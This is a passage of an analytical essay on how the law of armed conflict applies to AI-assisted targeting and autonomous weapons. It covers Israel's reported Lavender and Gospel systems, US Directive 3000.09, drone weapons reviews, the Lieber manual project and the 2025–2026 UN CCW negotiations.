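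If those figures are right, the software wrongly recommended about 3,700 people, though the figures do not show how many of them the IDF attacked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 recommendations in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that the target is male would not reveal that the software had mistaken a male civilian for a militant.

The IDF has denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and has described its systems as tools for analysts. According to an encyclopedia article, *AI assisted targeting in the Gaza Strip*, it also said that it bases strikes on a variety of assessments and intelligence, and does not attack when the expected collateral damage is excessive. That statement describes the IDF's policy but doesn't show how carefully officers followed it. A Washington Post investigation, republished by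 the NZ Herald, found that AI had rapidly refilled the IDF's bank of targets and that senior officers had argued for years about the quality of the intelligence AI gathered. RUSI, a British defence think tank, urged caution in *Israel's Targeting AI* about claims of what the systems can do, because Israel keeps most of the details secret.

Tal Mimran, Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco wrote *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) for Articles of War two months before the Lavender report, and did not mention Lavender. They covered a range of Israeli systems, from missile defence to border surveillance, but called Gospel the most contentious. They thought that reports of a factory for "mass assassinations" rested on misunderstandings of how armies work and what AI can do. They wrote that Gospel only recommends targets, that commanders may reject its recommendations, and that a commander has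 to authorise every target.

But they warned that commanders using Gospel, especially in heavy fighting, may trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. They also expected possible violations to be harder to investigate when a system can't show how it produced its output. In their view, Gospel is a new means of warfare that Israel ought to review for legality, even though Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

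By June 2024 the Lavender report had divided experts. Klaudia Klonowska, a former visiting researcher at the Lieber Institute, surveyed their views in *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), published in Articles of War. Mimran and Dahan maintained that the software was only a first step, after which operational, legal and intelligence authorities examined each target separately. Others doubted that anyone could take proper precautions so quickly. Klonowska pointed out that the IDF had not disclosed how long its legal reviews took.

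She also drew attention to the engineers, whom the other commentators had largely neglected. Someone has to decide whose data to label "Hamas operative" when training the software, and whether 90 per cent accuracy in tests is good enough. Those decisions affect whom an army attacks, but the law mostly addresses the people who plan and order attacks. Deeks had described a similar problem in her 2020 post on detention software.

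Andersin reached harsher conclusions than the 2024 posts did. She argued that a check as superficial as the reported one could never satisfy the principle of distinction, even if officers relied on it only occasionally. In her view, continuing to use the system was unlawful if the IDF knew it was flawed, had no safeguard to catch its mistakes and could foresee civilian deaths. She stated her main findings conditionally because they depend on the press reports. She also argued that forcing Palestinians through facial-recognition checkpoints might breach the Fourth Geneva Convention, which prohibits coercing protected civilians to obtain information.

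*Beyond the Headlines* and Andersin's post differ mainly on the facts. Mimran and his colleagues described the approval that IDF procedure requires, while Andersin relied on anonymous sources' accounts of how officers approved targets in practice. Both accounts could be true, because a commander can formally authorise a target in 20 seconds. The writers are much closer on the law. In a later article in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, Mimran wrote that an AI system may not target people without human involvement, because the law applies the standard of a reasonable commander, who must be human. That is stricter than Jensen's view that targeting without a human decision does not in itself violate the law.

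Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they could still disagree about the law. LOAC requires only feasible precautions, and it is unclear how much checking is feasible when software proposes targets faster than officers can examine them. Troops under fire may have only seconds, but an attack on a man at home can often wait, and an army that hurries through a long list has created its own shortage of time. Andersin's advice to slow down is therefore reasonable. It would be just as reasonable if human analysts had compiled the list, as Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey recognised in the debate Klonowska surveyed.

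### Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. It revised the directive in January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not ban autonomous weapons.

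That phrase requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Nobody has to control it by hand, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains. The directive thus leaves room for the position Schmitt defended, that the important judgements come before the attack. The word "appropriate" lets officials adjust the requirement to the weapon and the situation, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when officials have broken it.

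The directive adds a senior review. Unless an exemption applies, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before fielding. Exempt weapons include those that defend ships or bases under human supervision. Paul Scharre, who annotated the revised text for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), noted that the directive now provided the "bureaucratic machinery" to support these reviews.

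Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January 2026 memo on adopting AI faster had apparently removed the directive's human-judgement requirement. However, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the directive as in force on 21 April, and a writer on Articles of War treated it as current in June. The memo may still matter, because officials under orders to move quickly can accept less human judgement as "appropriate" even while the directive remains in force.

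The Congressional Research Service was writing about a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to the University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026). The directive could not have resolved the disagreement, since it permits the weapons Anthropic wanted to exclude.

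The United States promoted similar ideas abroad by launching the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators to avoid automation bias, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks wrote about the declaration for Articles of War in November 2023. Another post there discussed it alongside the military systems Nova 2 and Legion-X.

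The declaration is an example of the voluntary limits that Bendett and Kirichenko later recommended. It creates no legal obligations and has no body to check compliance. A government can therefore ignore it without withdrawing, so continued endorsement is weak evidence of what its armed forces do.

### Replicator and faster weapons reviews

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to counter China's rapid military build-up by fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Jenks's *The U.S. DoD Replicator Initiative and the Acquisition Process for Autonomous Weapons* (2024), published in Articles of War, is mostly about whether the Pentagon could buy the systems on time.

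Jenks found several uncertainties. Hicks wanted to keep China guessing, but the chairman of a House subcommittee complained that Congress and industry had no details either. The Pentagon planned to pool money from existing programmes and asked for no new funds in the first year. It was also unclear what would count as success, and one commentator thought that 2,000 systems would technically be enough. Jenks told readers to watch how many systems arrived and whether they included ships and ground vehicles as well as aircraft. These are useful measures of procurement, but they would not show whether legal reviewers were keeping up.

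In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a faster expansion of small drones. Michael Meier, an adjunct law professor at Georgetown University, then warned in Articles of War's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) that if lower-level units buy and adapt their own drones, new weapons could reach the battlefield without any legal review. The Pentagon holds that customary law does not require these reviews, so whether they continue depends on American policy.

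Each service currently has a senior lawyer review new weapons centrally. Meier would delegate this work to military lawyers nearer the front, with help from the central reviewers to keep decisions consistent. He also wants a procedure for reviewing weapons again after significant changes. Ukraine has used more than 300 models of drone, and its soldiers constantly adapt them, for example by fitting anti-tank weapons or parts of cluster munitions.

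Delegation makes sense when a soldier attaches a grenade to a drone, because a lawyer on the spot can see what has changed. It makes less sense for software, because an update may change which vehicles a drone recognises as tanks without any visible sign, and a lawyer near the front is unlikely to have the test data or engineers needed to notice. That lawyer may also be advising the commander who wants the weapon. Meier sensibly says that not every change needs a new review, but he doesn't explain how to recognise a significant change in software.

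### What American manufacturers have built

In June 2026, Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, argued in Articles of War's *Compliance by Design I* that manufacturers should build legal safeguards into a weapon from the start and not leave everything to its operator. His main examples came from the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters.

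Anduril's Lattice software turns an operator's general instruction into tasks for a team of aircraft and presents the sensor data on one screen. Shield AI's Hivemind has independent monitors that keep the AI within preset limits, and it produces logs for reviewers. Mako wrote that both systems propose actions but do not independently authorise lethal force. In a February 2026 test, Anduril's Fury aircraft switched between the two programs in flight and completed the same mission points with each.

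A week later, Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Articles of War, 2026) focused on the software. The Air Force now has a common architecture that lets it run different companies' programs on the same aircraft. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program used it on a four-hour test flight and carried out high-level commands from an operator on the ground. Such tests produce records that can help reviewers predict how a system will behave.

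Mako also listed serious limits. Companies keep many of their algorithms secret, which restricts what government reviewers can examine. Jamming makes the software harder to validate, and frequent remote updates make it harder to keep records current. An operator who supervises several aircraft in fast combat may not exercise much judgement over any of them.

He nevertheless concluded that the design features make compliance more feasible. This is plausible, but the tests he describes are weak evidence for it. They show that aircraft can fly a mission and change software, but not that they can distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one. The monitors in Hivemind follow an aviation standard for keeping an aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds, and an aircraft can stay within those bounds while flying towards the wrong target.

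Mako calls these systems "human-on-the-loop", a term that usually describes weapons that can attack unless a supervisor intervenes. If a person has to select every target, the systems fit the Congressional Research Service's description of semi-autonomous weapons, which it also calls "human in the loop". The companies have therefore not yet had to show that their aircraft can apply LOAC without human approval. They will have to if the Air Force wants the aircraft to keep attacking after an enemy jams the link. Jamming also pushed drone makers in Ukraine towards autonomy.

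## The AI manual and the UN talks, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, two groups tried to set out what the law requires when software helps choose or attack targets. Lawyers working with the Lieber Institute began a manual on existing law, and diplomats in Geneva worked on a text that many governments hoped to turn into a treaty.

### A manual on the Tallinn model

Schmitt and Watts lead the manual. Klaudia Klonowska, who had surveyed the experts' arguments about Lavender for the blog, is its managing director. The directors and drafters first met on 15 January 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's project page, *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. The page describes the manual as a "reliable practitioners' guide" for commanders and their lawyers. It is modelled on the Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations, in which experts set out numbered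 rules and explained their reasoning and disagreements in a commentary. Those manuals do not bind states, but government lawyers consult them.

Watts explained how the manual is being written at a Singapore workshop in April 2026, according to *AI Manual Workshop*, a summary by the host, the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law. Specialists draft the text, editors review it, and a "red team" checks it for errors and weak arguments. The project will later consult outside experts and governments. Watts said the project aimed to capture the range of reasonable legal views rather than promote one of them.

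The project began with LAWS and now covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The expansion was probably unavoidable after the dispute over Gospel and Lavender. Partner institutions have held workshops on naval law, cyber operations and state responsibility, as well as one with AI companies.

In Singapore, Watts named four problems for the drafters, which were how people and machines interact, how to classify data, how to explain the output of opaque systems, and how vulnerable those systems are. For example, an enemy could corrupt a weapon's training data in peacetime so that it misidentifies targets in a later war. Samuel White of the Singapore centre told the workshop that existing rules on sovereignty and the use of force give only partial guidance on such peacetime tampering. Another speaker, Thanapat Chatinakrob, wanted LOAC to protect civilian data that serves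 the same function as physical infrastructure. Without that protection, an attacker who disabled a hospital by wiping its data could claim to have damaged no civilian object.

The Lieber Institute expects work on the manual to extend into 2027, while NUS CIL's *CIL Contributes to New West Point Manual on International Law* gives 2028 as the publication year. The two dates are consistent if the drafters finish in 2027 and the book is published some months later.

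### Clarifying the law without making it

The drafters say they will explain existing law without creating new law. They plan to rely on the sources that the International Court of Justice applies, mainly treaties, custom and general principles of law. This works well for clear rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians, which covers drones without a new treaty.

The premise is harder to keep to where the law is vague. No treaty specifies, for example, whether 20 seconds is long enough to check a target that software has proposed. If the manual gave an answer and military lawyers followed it, armies would change their practice, which could over time help form customary law. Experts may also state as law something that other lawyers dispute. According to the second Tallinn Manual, a state must try to stop harmful cyber operations that it knows are passing through its territory. In 2026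 Articles of War published a post whose title denied that this obligation exists.

Zhixiong Huang, a law professor, argued at the Singapore workshop that the world needs a new binding treaty on military AI. He thought existing law left too much uncertain and could not deal with moral responsibility, gaps in accountability or the difficulty of making AI comply. He admitted that divisions among states, especially the major military powers, make a treaty politically difficult.

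A good manual could reduce the uncertainty Huang complained about, but it could not close a gap in accountability. If nobody is guilty of an unforeseen killing under existing law, explaining that law more carefully will not change the result. For such cases, another speaker, Mun-eon Park, suggested insurance schemes and compensation for victims, which governments would have to create. The drafters can keep to the manual's premise only if they are willing to write that the law has no answer on some points, and each such admission would strengthen Huang's case.

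Others see less need for new law. Pisal Chanty told the workshop that existing rules were a sufficient basis for regulating decision-support systems, though he worried about opaque software and rushed decisions. In *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, Dear and Pacholska reject new rules altogether, arguing that LOAC is technology-neutral and already holds people accountable when they delegate force to machines. Their argument covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and leaves open what more general systems would require. Pacholska had also co-written the blog's 2024 post on Gospel.

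Schmitt has argued since 2013 that the existing rules are adequate, so the red team and the consultations matter. Many of the project's partners are American military institutions or Western universities. Participants in Singapore wanted the manual to take account of what Southeast Asian states do, partly to strengthen its legitimacy.

### The New York vote and the rolling text

According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The GGE only had to agree on "elements of an instrument" by the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding.

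On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution urging the group to finish in time. According to Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Articles of War, 2026), 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The opponents were isolated, but any one of them could still block a decision in the CCW.

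The group worked from a draft called the rolling text, which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, described LAWS as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, cited the American LUCAS drone in the war on Iran to show that the problem is no longer theoretical. But a drone that only steers itself to a target someone has chosen would fall outside the rolling text's description.

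Most of the draft's prohibitions repeated existing law. For example, it banned the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also recommended more specific measures, using "should" for all of them. States should limit where and for how long a weapon operates, what types of target it attacks and how many times it attacks. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and restrict its use to "military objects". Read literally, this last measure would stop LAWS from targeting soldiers, which would avoid the problem of recognising someone who is wounded or surrendering.

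Campaigners want meaningful human control, a standard that still has no agreed definition. The draft called instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording, like the "appropriate levels" of judgement in the Pentagon's directive, lets one army require approval of every target while another requires only careful planning. Some delegations opposed even that at the March 2026 session, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The ICRC said at the same session that the text should go beyond restating existing rules by clarifying how the law applies to autonomous weapons and adding measures for their particular dangers.

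Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defended human control even if autonomous weapons follow the rules on attacks better than people do. This is a better reply to Jensen and Heller than predicting that the machines will perform badly. It is a moral argument about what the law ought to be, so states negotiating a treaty could adopt it, but the manual's drafters could not do so without abandoning their premise.

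### China's five criteria and Russia's objection

China says that it supports meaningful human control and would accept a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe". In the same post, Mako explained that China would ban very little. In a 2022 paper, China proposed to prohibit only weapons that meet all five of these criteria: they are lethal, allow no human intervention, cannot be switched off, have indiscriminate effects and evolve beyond human control. A drone that chose its own targets poorly would fall outside the ban if its operator could switch it off.

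Mako called this a remarkably narrow line, and it may be even narrower than he suggested. China would ban only weapons that meet all five criteria, and one of those is being indiscriminate by nature, which existing law already forbids. The prohibition would therefore probably not outlaw any weapon that is now legal. The rolling text at least treated indiscriminate weapons and weapons with unpredictable effects as separate cases, so either defect would be enough for a ban.

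Russia openly opposes new rules. It accepts that people must remain responsible for lethal force but insists that each state may decide how to exercise control. Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Articles of War, 2026) compares this position with Russia's conduct in the war in Ukraine. Russia argues in Geneva that autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law, and that the ability to intervene or switch off a weapon is one way to keep humans responsible. Its fibre-optic drones give pilots that ability, yet Russian pilots have used them to hunt civilians. In 2025, short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine and injured 3,288, a total 120 per cent higher than in 2024.

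Mako concluded that these systems are more likely to weaken compliance with the law than to strengthen it. His evidence against the Russian army is strong, but his evidence about autonomy is weaker, because a pilot who deliberately chases a cyclist would break the law with any weapon. The attacks also challenge the view that human control is the main protection for civilians, because a human was in control throughout. Such control helps protect them only if the person exercising it intends to obey the law and is held accountable for breaking it.

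### Public conscience and opinion polls

The rolling text of December 2025 also repeated, almost word for word, the Martens Clause that *Losing Humanity* had cited, which refers to custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". On a narrow reading, the clause is a reminder that a weapon no treaty bans can still be unlawful under customary rules. On a broad reading, a weapon can be unlawful because it offends humanity or the public conscience, even if it breaks no other rule.

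Human Rights Watch based a 2018 report on the clause, calling for urgent scrutiny of fully autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission, Russia said that appeals to humanity and public conscience could not be an absolute ground for restrictions. White thought the clause was still relevant, but the Singapore workshop also produced a blog post that called it "International Law's Favourite Rule That Nobody Uses".

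The broad reading requires some way of finding out what the public conscience demands, and campaigners have often turned to opinion polls. Most polls show that people find autonomous weapons deeply disturbing, according to a blog post from the ICRC (2017), which also warned of obvious problems with this evidence. A poll of a few countries does not represent humanity, and people may answer differently depending on whether the question describes a robot hunting soldiers or a gun protecting a ship from missiles.

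In 2026 the Lieber Institute's blog published *Using (and Abusing) Polling*, based on a longer article in the journal Philosophy & Technology. Polls are good evidence that voters would support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but poor evidence that the weapons are already illegal, because states, not voters, make customary law.

### When the weapon verifies its own target

The blog's most detailed contribution to the talks, *Target Selection by Machines* (Articles of War, 2026), appeared six days before the GGE's final session. In it, Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, divided the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target into four tasks. An attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that the thing about to be hit is that target. The last task matters because an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military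 objectives must still establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not, for example, an ice-cream van.

When a weapon selects its own target, the last task can happen only after launch. Sari's example was the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, build a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The Harpy detects a signal, compares it with the library and dives on the source, or breaks off if the radar goes silent. Sari argued that the machine therefore carries out part of the duty to verify.

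The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. In its view, an autonomous weapon's users must be satisfied when it starts operating that every strike it might make would be lawful, because nobody intervenes afterward. Sari replied that nobody can verify a particular target before the weapon has found it. Sari argued that if the law reserved every legal decision to humans, no autonomous weapon could comply, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw.

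Sari has found a gap in Schmitt's argument too, because people can't make every necessary judgement before launch if part of verification has to come later. But Sari may exaggerate how much law the machine applies. The Harpy matches signals, and people have already decided what a match means. The ICRC could answer that the operator must judge whether any signal in the area that matches the library will come from an enemy radar. That judgement becomes less reliable as the area and flight time grow, which is a good reason for the limits the ICRC wants on both.

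Sari considered three ways to handle decisions that arise after launch. The weapon could hand control back to a person, which would slow it down and, in Ukraine, would often fail because of jamming. Software could make the decision, but current systems cannot judge proportionality. Or the weapon could break off an attack whenever it might harm civilians or their property. The third option is the easiest to program and the safest for civilians, though an army would get less use out of the weapon.

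He advised the GGE to drop the word "identify" from its description, because people and machines share that task. He also wanted the text to say clearly that a machine may carry out legal assessments if a human is accountable for them. He preferred leaving human control undefined to defining it badly. He based his argument for delegation on a clause in the June 2026 draft requiring a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Operators could then know in advance how the weapon would perform and account for its performance afterwards.

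### What the September report kept and cut

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in a session that ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The report kept a description of LAWS, the need for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with LOAC. Human Rights Watch reported that some states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It referred only to LOAC, where earlier drafts had covered international law as a whole.

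The last of these cuts should trouble Sari as much as the campaigners, because someone who would let machines verify targets needs a rule on explainable machines more than someone who wants humans to make every decision.

According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose, and that a weapon still counts as LAWS if personnel choose a class of targets and leave it to find individual targets within that class. The Harpy would therefore probably count. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating that the report created no new law, that its references to human control set no new standard, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

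The following week, governments discussed what to do next at a meeting whose transcript the UN published as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and wanted a mandate to negotiate. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States praised the report and asked for several more years, with subgroups for technical and legal questions. India also favoured further deliberation. France said it could support negotiations but would accept whatever mandate won consensus.

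According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by then, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. A year earlier, Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, had counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, had described the Review Conference as the moment to turn common understandings into action.

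Articles of War published *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons* before that conference ended. The post conceded at the start that the GGE's report did little more than reiterate existing law, but argued that the time gained was valuable. Human Rights Watch also thought the report thin but useful, as a foundation for negotiations. Both accept that LOAC applies to these weapons, but they differ over whether states understand the weapons well enough to start writing binding rules. Waiting might produce better rules, but armies are already fielding the weapons, which will be harder to restrict once generals depend on them.

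### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to begin negotiations. They wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarised reporting by the Guardian. More than 100 states wanted new law. After an all-night session, the attempt failed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

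The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker result to both Russian and American opposition.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The wording goes a little further than the previous mandate, since the group now has to work on an instrument and not only on its elements, but Russia can still veto any sentence of the instrument. Cox had warned against a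 treaty without the major powers, but the November result shows that waiting for them also has drawbacks.

On 4 December the Lieber Institute's emerging technologies page had no posts about the November decision. The new mandate runs until 2028, when the Singapore centre expects the manual to appear, so military lawyers may have the experts' account of existing law before governments agree on any new rules.
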